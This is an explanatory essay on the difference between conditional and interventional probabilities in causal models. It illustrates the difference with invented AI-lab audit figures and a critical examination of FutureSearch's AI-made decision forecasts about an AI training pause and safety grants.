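# Conditioning versus intervening in probabilistic models used for AI strategy

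## Observing an event and bringing it about

Conditioning and intervening are two ways of supposing that an event happens in a probabilistic model. Conditioning on an event means keeping only the possibilities in which it happens and asking how likely an outcome is among them. Intervening means supposing that somebody makes the event happen, regardless of what would otherwise have caused or prevented it, and asking how likely the outcome is then. The two probabilities can be equal or very different. For example, an event that usually accompanies some harm may reduce that harm when somebody brings it about.

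The difference matters for AI strategy, the work of deciding what governments, companies and funders should do about increasingly capable AI. Planners can't try different choices over the same decade and compare the results, so they rely on scenario tools. These are models, surveys or programs that estimate how the future looks given some event, such as a treaty or a pause in training. They usually condition on the event, but a planner who could help bring about the treaty needs an estimate of the effect of intervening.

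The conditional probability of Y given X, written P(Y | X), is the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of X. This calculation does not take into account how X came about. The interventional probability, P(Y | do(X)), is the probability that Y would have if somebody set X from outside, overriding its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses a barometer to explain why the extra symbol is needed. A low reading is normally a reason to expect a storm, but someone who tampers with the barometer to make it read low learns nothing about the weather. A model that conditions only on the fact that the barometer reads low will forecast a storm in both cases.

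### Bayesian networks

Analysts usually work with both quantities using a Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram and a table for each variable. Each variable is a node in the diagram, with arrows running into it from its "parents", the variables it directly depends on. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's table gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

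Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, uses a network of five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Season has arrows to rain and to sprinkler. Both of those have arrows to wet, and wet has an arrow to slippery. To find the probability of any complete state of affairs, one takes the matching entry from each table and multiplies:

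P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

This product is the network's factorisation. With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables there are 64 possible states, so a full list of probabilities needs 63 independent numbers, while the five tables need only 17. The tables need fewer numbers because some arrows are missing. For instance, there is no arrow from season to slippery, which means that in this network the season affects slipperiness only through rain, sprinklers and wet pavement.

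So far the arrows only show how the joint distribution is factored, and more than one diagram can represent the same distribution. Reversing the arrow between season and rain and rewriting the two tables gives exactly the same probability for every state. Read causally, though, the reversed diagram would wrongly imply that seeding clouds could change the season. A network supports conclusions about interventions only when its arrows run from causes to effects, and the joint probabilities can't show which of these two diagrams meets that condition.

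### Entering evidence and cutting arrows

Suppose someone sees that the sprinkler is on. When the analyst enters this as evidence, the software fixes the variable at "on" and applies Bayes' rule to everything else. Wet pavement becomes more likely. The probabilities of the causes also change. Because sprinklers run in dry seasons, a dry season becomes more likely and rain less likely.

Now suppose somebody walks over and turns the sprinkler on. The pavement gets wet as before, but the act is no evidence about the season. To represent it, the analyst deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and fixes the sprinkler at "on". As Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, put it, the variable now has no parents, and its table gives the chosen value probability 1. One factor drops out of the product and the rest stay as they were:

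P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler = on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler = on) × P(slippery | wet)

An intervention that sets X to x divides the joint probability of each state in which X = x by P(x | parents of X) and gives every other state probability zero. Conditioning on X = x differs only in dividing by P(x), which is the same for every remaining state. This keeps the remaining states in their original proportions, so states in which the parents of X made x likely stay over-represented. Dividing by P(x | parents of X) removes this over-representation.

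The recipe assumes that acting on X leaves the other tables unchanged, which Pearl calls the autonomy of mechanisms. This assumption would fail if turning the sprinkler on by hand also drained the tank that feeds the gutters, and the analyst would then have to change a second table.

*Interventions and counterfactuals*, a manual page for the Bayesian network package bnlearn, uses a network of ten numerical variables to estimate the probability that the ninth is below 3 when the eighth equals 6.9. The estimate is 0.128 when 6.9 is entered as evidence and 0.455 when it is imposed as an intervention. The eighth variable has no influence on the ninth, but the seventh influences both, so a high value of the eighth is evidence that the seventh is high too. Imposing a value on the eighth gives no information about the seventh, so 0.455 is an estimate of how often the ninth variable falls below 3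 regardless of the eighth.

### An invented example: safety audits

Suppose there are 10,000 AI labs and 30% of them build hazardous systems. A regulator sends its auditors mostly where the danger is, so 80% of the hazardous labs get an audit and 10% of the others do. The audits work. They halve the yearly risk of a serious incident, from 20% to 10% at hazardous labs and from 2% to 1% at the rest. All of these numbers are made up. One year looks like this:

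| Labs | Number | Incidents | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous, audited | 2,400 | 240 | 10% |
| Hazardous, unaudited | 600 | 120 | 20% |
| Other, audited | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Other, unaudited | 6,300 | 126 | 2% |
| **All audited** | 3,100 | 247 | 8.0% |
| **All unaudited** | 6,900 | 246 | 3.6% |

Audited labs have more than twice the incident rate of unaudited ones. These rates are correct conditional probabilities, and an insurer that knows only whether a lab has been audited, for example, would be right to use them to price the lab's policy.

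A legislator deciding whether to make audits compulsory instead needs to know how audits would change the number of incidents. If every lab is audited, the 3,000 hazardous labs have 300 incidents and the other 7,000 have 70, for a total of 370, or 3.7%. If no lab is audited, the figures are 600 and 140, or 7.4%. Audits halve the risk for every lab, as assumed, but comparing audited with unaudited labs makes them appear to increase it.

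Both calculations average the same two rates for audited labs, 10% and 1%. They differ in the weights. Among labs that have had an audit, 77% are hazardous, and conditioning uses that share. Under universal auditing 30% are hazardous, as in the population at large. With z standing for the lab's type:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X), summed over z

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z), summed over z

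The lower line is the back-door adjustment formula. A back-door path is a route between X and Y in the diagram that begins with an arrow pointing into X. Here the only one runs from audit back to hazard and forward to incident. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes the back-door criterion as formalising the idea that the gap between the two quantities comes from such paths. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) gives two conditions for the formula to be valid with a set of observed variables Z: no variable in Z may lie downstream of X, and Z must block every back-door path.

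Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it in a chain or forks out from it. If two arrows on the path collide in a variable, the path is already blocked, and holding fixed that variable or anything downstream of it opens the path. The condition about variables downstream of the cause prevents a different mistake. Suppose audits prevent incidents by getting labs to patch their systems. An analyst who compares only equally well-patched labs removes the effect the comparison was meant to measure.

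Real policies mostly shift the probability of X rather than set X for everybody, and the same tables cover those cases too. Moving from the regulator's current practice to universal auditing prevents 123 incidents a year (493 down to 370). Auditing the 600 hazardous labs that the regulator now misses prevents 60 of these, and preventing the other 63 takes 6,300 further audits. A legislator with a limited budget would want to know this, but the bottom two rows of the table don't show it.

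### How the two quantities come apart

Hazard in this example is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. Confounding is probably the most familiar reason for P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) to differ, and it can make them differ even when the action has no effect on the outcome.

Reverse causation is another. Suppose now that nobody has recorded which labs are hazardous, and an analyst has only the two bottom rows. The figures would come out the same if audits did nothing and the regulator simply reacted to trouble, auditing about half of the labs that have just had an incident (247 of 493) and 30% of those that have not (2,853 of 9,507). They would also come out the same if there were no hazardous type of lab and audits were themselves the danger, perhaps because auditors carry copies of the models around on laptops. The three stories fit the data equally well and give three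 different answers to the legislator:

| What lies behind the figures | Incident rate if all labs get an audit | Incident rate if none do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard attracts audits and causes incidents; audits halve the risk | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Incidents trigger audits; audits have no effect | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Audits cause incidents | 8.0% | 3.6% |

The middle row follows the rule that if X has no causal effect on Y, then P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y). *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) gives this rule as one of several shortcuts.

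The two quantities can also differ because of how cases were selected into the data. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with two independent coins. Once somebody reports that at least one of them came up tails, the coins are no longer independent, because if one shows heads, the other must show tails. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and it arises whenever one selects on a common effect of two things. Imagine a journalist's database that lists a lab only if it has had an audit or an incident. It would hold 3,346 of the 10,000 labs. Only 8.0% of the audited labs in it have had an incident, but all of the unaudited labs have, because an unaudited lab is listed only if it has had one. Audits therefore look highly protective in this database, and they would even if they had no effect.

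### When seeing and doing agree

The cleanest way to make the two numbers agree is to randomise. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so nothing about the subjects can influence it. This has the same effect as deleting the arrows into the treatment in the model. If the regulator chose half of the labs by lot and audited them, about 1,500 of the 5,000 audited labs would be hazardous. Those labs would have 150 incidents and the other 3,500 would have 35, a rate of 3.7% across the audited half. The rate in the unaudited half would be 7.4%. The legislator could then answer the question using ordinary conditional probabilities computed from the trial's records. Pearl explains P(Y | do(X)) as the quantity that a controlled experiment with random assignment normally measures.

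A trial's result holds only for the population that took part and the treatment as delivered. Applying it elsewhere requires further assumptions about how the settings differ. In AI strategy, the more basic problem is that there is often no set of cases to randomise across. A regulator could assign audits at random, but a worldwide treaty can't be randomised because there is only one world.

Without a trial, an analyst can estimate the effect of an intervention by adjusting for a set of variables that blocks the back-door paths. The set need not include every common cause. In the sprinkler network, the back-door path from sprinkler to pavement runs through season and then rain, so an analyst with no record of the season can still work out the sprinkler's effect on the pavement by adjusting for rain.

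Sometimes no adjustment is necessary. In this network, rain and sprinklers affect slipperiness only through wetness, so wet pavement is equally slippery whether somebody hosed it down or found it wet. Pearl also shows that, given the values of X and all its parents, the probabilities are the same whether X arose naturally or by intervention. A lab that knows it is hazardous can therefore take its risk directly from the first table, 10% with an audit and 20% without, regardless of how the audit comes about.

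### What do-calculus adds, and what it needs

Analysts cannot adjust for hazard if nobody has measured it, but they may still be able to compute the effect of audits on incidents. Suppose audits reduce incidents only by getting labs to patch their systems, and hazard affects patching only through audits. An analyst could then estimate how much audits raise patching, estimate how much patching lowers incidents among labs with the same audit status, and combine the two results. This is Pearl's front-door criterion. Identification means showing that an interventional probability follows from the available probabilities and stated causal assumptions.

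Do-calculus turns identification into a matter of rules. There are three, and each applies only if the diagram, with certain arrows deleted, passes a test for blocked paths. Roughly, one may drop an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, replace do(X) by a plain observation of X when no back-door path is open, and drop an action that cannot affect the outcome. The audit formula takes two steps. Start from

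P(incident | do(audit)) = Σ P(incident | do(audit), hazard) × P(hazard | do(audit))

An audit cannot change the type of lab being audited, so the last term becomes P(hazard). Conditioning on hazard blocks every back-door path, so the do in the other term becomes an ordinary observation. The resulting expression contains only quantities that one can read from records.

Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that the three rules of do-calculus are complete in the standard setting, meaning that if observational data and a diagram determine an effect, some sequence of the rules will derive it. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm completeness for the classical problems but show that it fails when the inputs are an arbitrary mix of observational and experimental distributions.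 Their counterexample has four observed variables and data on three of the possible pairs. Those data determine the joint distribution of a pair that nobody observed together, but no sequence of do-calculus steps and ordinary probability manipulations derives it. Someone who assembles a model from scattered surveys and reports therefore can't conclude from a failed derivation that the data don't determine the answer.

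The more important limit is that the rules always require a diagram, which somebody has to supply. The three audit stories above illustrate a general result. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), the distribution of the observed variables never determines all the interventional distributions without added assumptions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a related theorem for almost all causal models. The data alone can at most narrow the answer to a range.

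Pearl concludes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational data cannot test. This applies to confounding too, so no statistical procedure can detect it without such assumptions. More data tends to bring analysts together when they disagree about the value of an ordinary statistical parameter, but data from more labs won't settle a disagreement about whether hazard or incidents prompt audits. Pearl adds that a model's assumptions lie mainly in its missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow means claiming there is no influence, while drawing one only admits that influence is possible. Readers checking a causal model should therefore spend most of their time on the missing arrows.

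### Whether ordinary probability is enough

Researchers disagree about whether interventions need special notation. Pearl has insisted for decades that they do, while the statistician Andrew Gelman has called it "baffling" that Pearl and colleagues wrap statistical problems in causal structure. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* that ordinary probability is enough, provided the modeller writes down a joint distribution over every setting of interest, including the one in which somebody has intervened.

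The paper's running example is aspirin. In one simulated population, doubling an assigned dose would halve the expected length of a headache, but people who take more aspirin have longer headaches on average because their headaches are worse to begin with. The paper notes that conditioning on the dose therefore gives the wrong answer about the effect of assigning it. The remedy is to duplicate the variables, so that severity, dose and duration each have a counterpart in an imagined world where somebody assigns the dose. The modeller then specifies that headaches are equally severe in both worlds and that bodies respond to aspirin in the same way, but that severity influences the dose only in the actual world. Given data from the actual world, standard probability theory yields the expected duration in the imagined one without using the do-operator.

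This seems mathematically right, and Pearl had come close to it. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* represents an intervention as an extra parent of X, a switch with one position for leaving X alone and one for each value that somebody might impose. Conditioning on the switch's position gives P(Y | do(X)). Pearl objected that modellers would have to foresee every action and add a node for it, and that deriving the effects from the diagram is less work. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek trace much of the disagreement between evidential and causal decision theory to the same choice between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an act that brings it about.

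None of this makes P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) equal, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues themselves define an effect as confounded when the two differ. In the aspirin model, the probability of a long headache given the dose a person took differs from the probability given the dose somebody assigned. Both are conditional probabilities, but they condition on different variables. The argument also still needs causal assumptions. They are now assumptions about what the two worlds share, and data from the actual world cannot confirm them. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), writing as statisticians in *Causal Inference*, likewise hold that causal work needs assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. For the user of a scenario tool, the useful question is whether the model contains a variable for somebody bringing the event about. If it contains only the event, conditioning on it gives P(Y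 | X).

### Three forms of scenario tool

Tools of this kind mostly take one of three forms. One is a Bayesian network in which the user clicks on a variable, fixes its value and watches the other probabilities change. The software normally treats the fixed value as evidence, so a user who sets "audit" to "yes" in the network above will see the incident probability rise from 4.9% to 8.0% and may well mistake this for the effect of an audit. The probability of "hazardous" also jumps from 30% to 77%, which is a sign of the mistake because no audit could cause that. If the arrows are causal, the user or the software need only cut those that run into the variable to calculate the effect of setting it. But if the network's builder chose the arrows only to match the correlations, cutting them produces a number with no particular meaning.

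Another form is a simulation that researchers run many times with random inputs. They then keep only the runs that end a certain way and look for what those runs have in common. This filtering conditions on an outcome, so inputs that the program drew independently become correlated among the runs that are kept, like the two coins. It also gives the probability of the action given the result, rather than the result given the action. In the invented example, for example, half of the labs with incidents had been audited, against 30% of the labs without. Intervening is easy in a simulation because the mechanisms are in the code. One can fix the variable by hand, leave the rest of the program alone and run it again. This gives an interventional probability inside the simulation, which is only as reliable as the program's causal assumptions.

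In the remaining form, which has no diagram or code, somebody asks a panel of forecasters how likely an outcome is if some event occurs. The organisers can usually score answers only if the event happens, and they void the question otherwise, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report P(Y | X), taking into account everything the event would reveal about the world. A well-informed forecaster should put the probability of an incident at 8.0% for a lab that gets an audit next year and 3.6% for a lab that does not. To ask about the effect of auditing, the question would have to specify how the audit comes about, for example by lottery, and the organisers could then score it only if somebody held the lottery. Forecasters may also read the question differently. If some answer 8.0% and others, who take "if" to mean "if we made it so", answer 3.7%, the panel's median will combine answers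 to two different questions.

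## A forecast of what follows a pause on AI training

A forecast about AI legislation shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a 2026 post by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-made forecasts, uses the example of a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause on frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models. For this decision, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 estimated the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. Its estimate was about 62% if the United States legislated a pause before the end of 2026 and about 8% if it did not.

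According to the rationale that came with these forecasts, a pause had a 1.5% chance, because a Republican Congress and an administration that favours fast AI development would have to adopt the most aggressive measure available within weeks. They would probably do so only after something had gone badly wrong, so a future with a pause is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". The shock is a confounder because it makes both the pause and the damage more likely. The gap between the disaster forecasts therefore does not show that a pause would make a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

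The shock could also be the damage itself. As the post words the question, a billion-dollar AI accident that frightened Congress into a pause would count towards the 62%. That part of the figure would reflect reverse causation, as with the regulator who audits labs after their incidents.

FutureSearch's writer considers this a well-reasoned conditional forecast and thinks the question was at fault. The forecast does seem to move in the right direction, but the size of the jump from 8% to 62% is harder to trust. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds, which researchers can replay thousands of times to learn the true probabilities. In one test, the researchers stopped eight strategy games at turn 60, asked for forecasts, then revealed one true fact about the later course of the game and asked again. Where the fact should have moved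 a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models usually moved it in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. None of them beat a simple base rate from other games that ignored the fact. The models mostly ran with little reasoning effort, so a model that reasons for longer may do better.

### A useful pause that fits the forecasts

Even if all three of Opus 5's numbers are right, they are compatible with a pause that reduces the risk. An invented model with one extra variable, the shock, is enough to show this. Suppose a shock has a probability of 5%. Congress passes a pause with probability 25% after a shock and 0.26% otherwise. Without a pause, the probability of damage is 92% after a shock and 4.7% otherwise, and a pause cuts both figures by a fifth. In 100,000 imagined futures, rounded to whole numbers, this gives:

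| Futures | Number | With damage | Probability of damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock, pause | 1,250 | 920 | 73.6% |
| Shock, no pause | 3,750 | 3,450 | 92% |
| No shock, pause | 247 | 9 | 3.8% |
| No shock, no pause | 94,753 | 4,453 | 4.7% |
| **All with a pause** | 1,497 | 929 | 62% |
| **All without a pause** | 98,503 | 7,903 | 8.0% |

The bottom two rows match the forecasts. A pause occurs in 1.5% of futures. It lowers the risk in every future, but the futures with a pause are far more dangerous, because 84% of them also contain a shock, compared with fewer than 4% of the futures without a pause.

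To find the effect of imposing a pause, one cuts the arrow from shock to pause and gives shocks their ordinary 5% weight:

P(damage | do(pause)) = 0.05 × 0.736 + 0.95 × 0.0376 = 7.3%

P(damage | do(no pause)) = 0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.047 = 9.1%

The pause therefore prevents damage in nearly 2 of every 100 futures, although the conditional forecasts make it appear to cause damage in 54.

None of this is evidence that a real pause would help, since the cut of a fifth was an assumption. Keeping the probabilities of shocks and pauses but changing the damage rates gives models in which the pause does nothing or makes matters worse, perhaps by moving training to less careful developers abroad. All three models below reproduce the 62%, the 8% and the 1.5%:

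| Assumed effect of a pause on the risk | Damage after a shock, no pause | Damage otherwise, no pause | Risk if someone imposes a pause | Risk if someone prevents one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts it by a fifth | 92% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| None | 73% | 5.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Raises it by a fifth | 61% | 5.9% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

A policymaker who knows only Opus 5's three numbers has no way to choose between these rows.

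Another mismatch is that no single policymaker can impose a pause. The policymaker in the example is choosing whether to back a pause, which at most makes it more likely. Suppose backing raises the chance of a pause after a shock from 25% to 35% and changes nothing otherwise. In the model where pauses help, this lowers the total risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A forecast for this policymaker should condition on an intervention that sets whether they back a pause, and it would show a much smaller difference than either pair of numbers above.

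### Bounds without causal assumptions

One can also ask what the three forecasts imply with no causal model at all. The economist Charles Manski worked out the answer for problems of this type in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) sets out the derivation. It splits the possible futures into those that would have had a pause anyway and those that would not. In the first group, imposing a pause changes nothing, so the 62% applies. In the second group nobody knows what an imposed pause would do. Writing q for the unknown probability of damage there,

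P(damage | do(pause)) = 0.62 × 0.015 + q × 0.985

The forecasts are consistent with any total from 0.9% to 99.4%. The total would be 0.9% if an imposed pause prevented every disaster in the second group (q = 0), and 99.4% if it caused a disaster in every future in that group (q = 1).

In this formula, the alarming 62% contributes only 0.9 percentage points, so it matters little to the decision. The rest depends on q, which is 6.4%, 8.0% and 9.6% in the three invented models. People who disagree about a pause are mostly disagreeing about q, which Opus 5's forecasts do not determine.

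The same reasoning gives a narrow range for preventing a pause. The 8% applies to 98.5% of futures and the other 1.5% are unknown, so the risk lies between 7.9% and 9.4%. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives the general rule that the width of the range is 1 − P(X = x), or one minus the probability of the action. Forecasts can therefore tightly bound the consequences of carrying on as expected, but they put only very loose bounds on the consequences of a rare action, which are often what planners want to know.

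Subtracting one range from the other puts the effect of a pause between a fall of about 8 points and a rise of about 92. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always exactly 100 points wide and always includes zero, so without further assumptions even perfect conditional forecasts can't show whether an action helps. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often so conservative.

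The range narrows under further assumptions, such as the textbook's example that a treatment never harms anybody. If a pause never causes a disaster that would not have happened without it, the risk under an imposed pause lies between 0.9% and 8.8%. But this assumes the direction of the effect, which is a large part of what the policymaker wanted to find out.

Even the wide bounds hold only if an imposed pause works like one that would have come about anyway. A frightened Congress might write a stricter law than a reluctant Congress would, and agencies might enforce it harder. In that case, the 62% might not apply even to the small group of futures that would have had a pause regardless.

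### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch's remedy is a product that it calls decision forecasts. The company does not offer it as a general solution. It mentions earlier repairs, such as randomising the decision, which the blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, had catalogued in 2022, and notes that users of forecasting platforms can sometimes word a pair of conditional questions so that the answers are mostly causal. It considers all of these partial, and the wording in particular skilled work that is easy to get wrong. Instead, it restricts the problem to decisions that meet four conditions:

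1. A specific person is deciding. With a committee, a forecaster starts reasoning about what would bring its members to agree.
2. That person supplies the context.
3. The decision is soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict how the world will change before it is made.
4. The decision is hard to undo. If Congress can pass next month what it rejected this month, the "no" branch contains a lot of delayed "yes".

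The company says that these conditions come from watching conditional forecasts fail and have no basis in theory. Still, causal theory gives a reason to expect them to help, since conditioning and intervening agree once a forecaster knows everything that influences a choice. A single person's reasons are easier to list than a legislature's, and the person can provide them. A short delay leaves little time for new influences to appear. The fourth condition instead keeps the options distinct. A grant decision comes close to meeting all four, since the donor and the forecaster can read the same application and the donor can't easily get the money back.

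The rest of the remedy is a paragraph telling the forecaster to imagine being "in the room with the decision maker" and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster should count every downstream consequence, including other people's reactions. This fits the formal definition of an intervention. FutureSearch's *Decision*, a reference page for programmers, adds that the forecast should follow causal mechanisms and ignore what the choice would reveal about the world.

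This line can be hard to draw in practice. Other funders may see a public grant as a sign that somebody believes in the project, and give more as a result. That is an effect of the grant and should count. The forecaster also learns from the grant that an informed donor liked the project, which should not count. The forecast therefore depends on an AI system following a one-paragraph instruction in English to keep the two apart.

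Users can replace the default assumptions, for instance by specifying that the donation is anonymous or that no other funder will step in. A donation's causal effect depends on whether the donor also advises the project and on how others respond, so a user has to specify the intervention before anyone can forecast its effect. FutureSearch's writer admits to having once thought of that effect as a single well-defined number.

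FutureSearch still sells ordinary conditional forecasts. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises users to switch to a decision forecast when they control the condition. But it also says the paired results let them "read off how much the condition moves the answer", and one of its examples is a forecast of AI labs' revenue if US export controls tighten. An official who sets export controls could easily mistake that output for the effect of tightening them.

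### Eighteen grant proposals

The main published trial of the method is FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. In late July 2026 the company collected 18 AI safety proposals with funding goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. For each, it forecast the same kind of outcome at three levels of funding: nothing, part of the remaining goal, and all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

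The outcome was that a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action by the end of 2028 that relied on the project's new work. The company then wrote a specific version for each organisation. Three of the results were:

| Organisation | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No grant | Partial grant | Full grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 parliamentarians from non-US G7 legislatures or the European Parliament listed on its statements | 39% | 54% ($250,000) | 70% ($1 million) |
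| Transluce, an AI oversight lab | Two leading labs or government institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | 21% | 25% ($500,000) | 31% ($1.96 million) |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Journalism it supported cited in two official government proceedings | 78% | 79% ($50,000) | 81% ($171,000) |

The ControlAI forecast explains how a grant would affect the outcome. It started from 120 to 130 qualifying signatories, so the group would need about four more a month for 29 months. It estimated that $250,000 would pay for work in Canada and Germany that brings in 25 to 45 extra signatures, and that a large public grant would also encourage other funders. Tarbell gains little from a grant because it will probably reach its outcome without one. A donor who looked only at the probability of success after a full grant would have ranked Tarbell above ControlAI, but the gaps suggest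 that ControlAI's outcome depends far more on the money. FutureSearch warns against using the gaps to rank the groups by merit, since the outcomes and grant amounts differ.

The company also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf agent, with the same background and causal framing. For Transluce without a grant, Claude forecast 25% and FutureSearch 21%. For ControlAI, the forecasts were 55% and 39%, partly because Claude accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, they were 28% and 11%, and Claude had found relevant evidence that FutureSearch missed. That 17-point difference is about as large as the 16 points FutureSearch expected a full grant of $2.47 million to add. The two forecasters evidently still disagreed about the facts, even with the same causal framing.

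### Testing the remedy

A decision forecast comes without a causal graph, so critics can't check one for missing arrows. FutureSearch presents the lack of a graph as a convenience, and human advisers do often give causal advice without drawing one. Critics can still check the written rationale for reasoning about what the choice reveals, but finding none is only weak evidence that the forecast avoids it, because a shock may affect the probability without being mentioned in the rationale.

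Outcomes will not settle the matter either. None of the grant questions has to resolve before the end of 2028, and each proposal will receive only one level of funding. If a donor gives ControlAI $1 million, the outcome can be compared with the 70% forecast but not with the 39% forecast, so it can't test the difference between them, which is what the donor paid for. Over many grants, one could check whether the forecasts for the chosen options were well calibrated, but even that check can favour the wrong forecaster, because people don't choose at random. In the shock example, 7.3% is the correct forecast for an imposed pause. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If Congress passes a pause in the usual way, most likely after a shock, the correct causal forecast would score 0.53 on average and the conditional forecast of 62%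 would score 0.24.

FutureSearch therefore relies on its record with ordinary questions. It reports a score of 0.116 for its forecaster on its own benchmark of 2,386 resolved questions, against 0.120 for Claude Opus 5. The forecaster combines several runs, including one from Opus 5, so the remedy partly relies on the model that produced the 62%. The benchmark tests predictions of what happened, not estimates of what a decision changed. FutureSearch's *Fire the CEO*, which estimates how new chief executives would affect share prices, nevertheless goes directly from "prediction market level accuracy" to putting a price on each replacement.

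That step needs evidence, because a forecaster can be good at predicting outcomes but poor at predicting the effects of interventions. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in two vaccination experiments. In the Swedish one, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among participants held back for testing. Models trained on a pilot sample from the experiment predicted fairly well who would get vaccinated, but underestimated the payment's effect at 1.6 to 2.8 points, close to the effect that happened to appear in the small pilot. They calculate that an effect of 5 points changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. That is half of FutureSearch's lead over Opus 5, so a forecaster could miss such effects completely and still rank first on the company's benchmark.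 The study's models are much smaller than the ones FutureSearch uses, so the experiment is better evidence about the scoring than about what current systems can do.

Simulated worlds allow a direct test, because researchers can run the same world with and without an intervention. Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic and asked models to predict the number of new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models they scored beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. For the 17 models that also had a score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, the correlation between the two scores was 0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to infer skill on one test from skill on the other, though it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

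The best evidence in the company's favour comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the published plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, in units of squared standard deviations, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' stated ranges were also about the right width. So AI systems can forecast the size of effects, and researchers can check those forecasts.

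It is less clear how far this carries over to decision forecasts. Of the 39 papers in Vivalt's initial sample, 37 used a randomised design. Conditioning and intervening agree in such studies, so a model that always reasoned as Opus 5 did about the pause would forecast their results no less accurately. The test measures knowledge of how treatments work, but not whether a forecaster can ignore what a choice reveals, which is the problem that decision forecasts are meant to solve. It also covers programmes that economists could try out on many people, which nobody can do with a national pause.

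FutureSearch's own published checks mostly test consistency. Its *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* forecast the earnings per share of eight companies three years ahead, depending on whether the board kept or replaced the chief executive, and then repeated the forecasts. The gap between the two options had the same sign in 15 of the 16 results. FutureSearch says this increases its trust in the recommendations, but a forecaster with a fixed misconception would be just as consistent.

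Another check in the same post is less reassuring than FutureSearch suggests. FutureSearch forecast the same earnings without mentioning a decision, which should give roughly the "keep" figure if the framing is neutral. For Boeing, this plain forecast was $5.93, while the decision forecast was $7.13 for keeping the chief executive and $5.93 for replacing them. At four of the eight companies, changing the framing moved the median at least as much as changing the chief executive did. FutureSearch considers the differences small compared with the overall uncertainty about earnings. It also researches both options together so that shared errors cancel, which probably makes the difference between the two forecasts more reliable than either forecast alone, but neither point shows that the difference is correct.

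The wording of the options matters too. *Fire the CEO* forecast that Intuit's shares would gain 3.0% after a year if a named and willing successor took over within weeks. In the later post, the board removes the chief executive before starting to search for a successor, and the median share price after three years was about 3% lower than if the board kept the incumbent. The two forecasts differ in the intervention as well as the horizon, so both could be right. "A pause" is at least as vague as "firing the CEO", since it could mean a short halt by agreement or a long one that agencies enforce against unwilling companies.

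All of these checks come from FutureSearch, which sells forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an outside user reports paying $8 in credits for one. FutureSearch publishes its instructions and many of its caveats, which makes this criticism possible. But it chose the tests, and none of them compares a predicted effect with a measured one.

The company has also become less strict about when to use the tool. Its first post says of the pause, "We didn't fix this example", and the four conditions suggest why, since Congress has many deciders and can pass next month what it rejects today. Yet FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*, a series of guides for users, recommends the tool whenever the "if" is someone's decision, including a regulator's or a government's. The published grant forecasts included no facts about the donor, although context from the decider is one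 of the conditions. Another guide in the series applies the method to replacing Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, after an ordinary forecast gave a 96% chance that he would still be chief executive in mid-2027.

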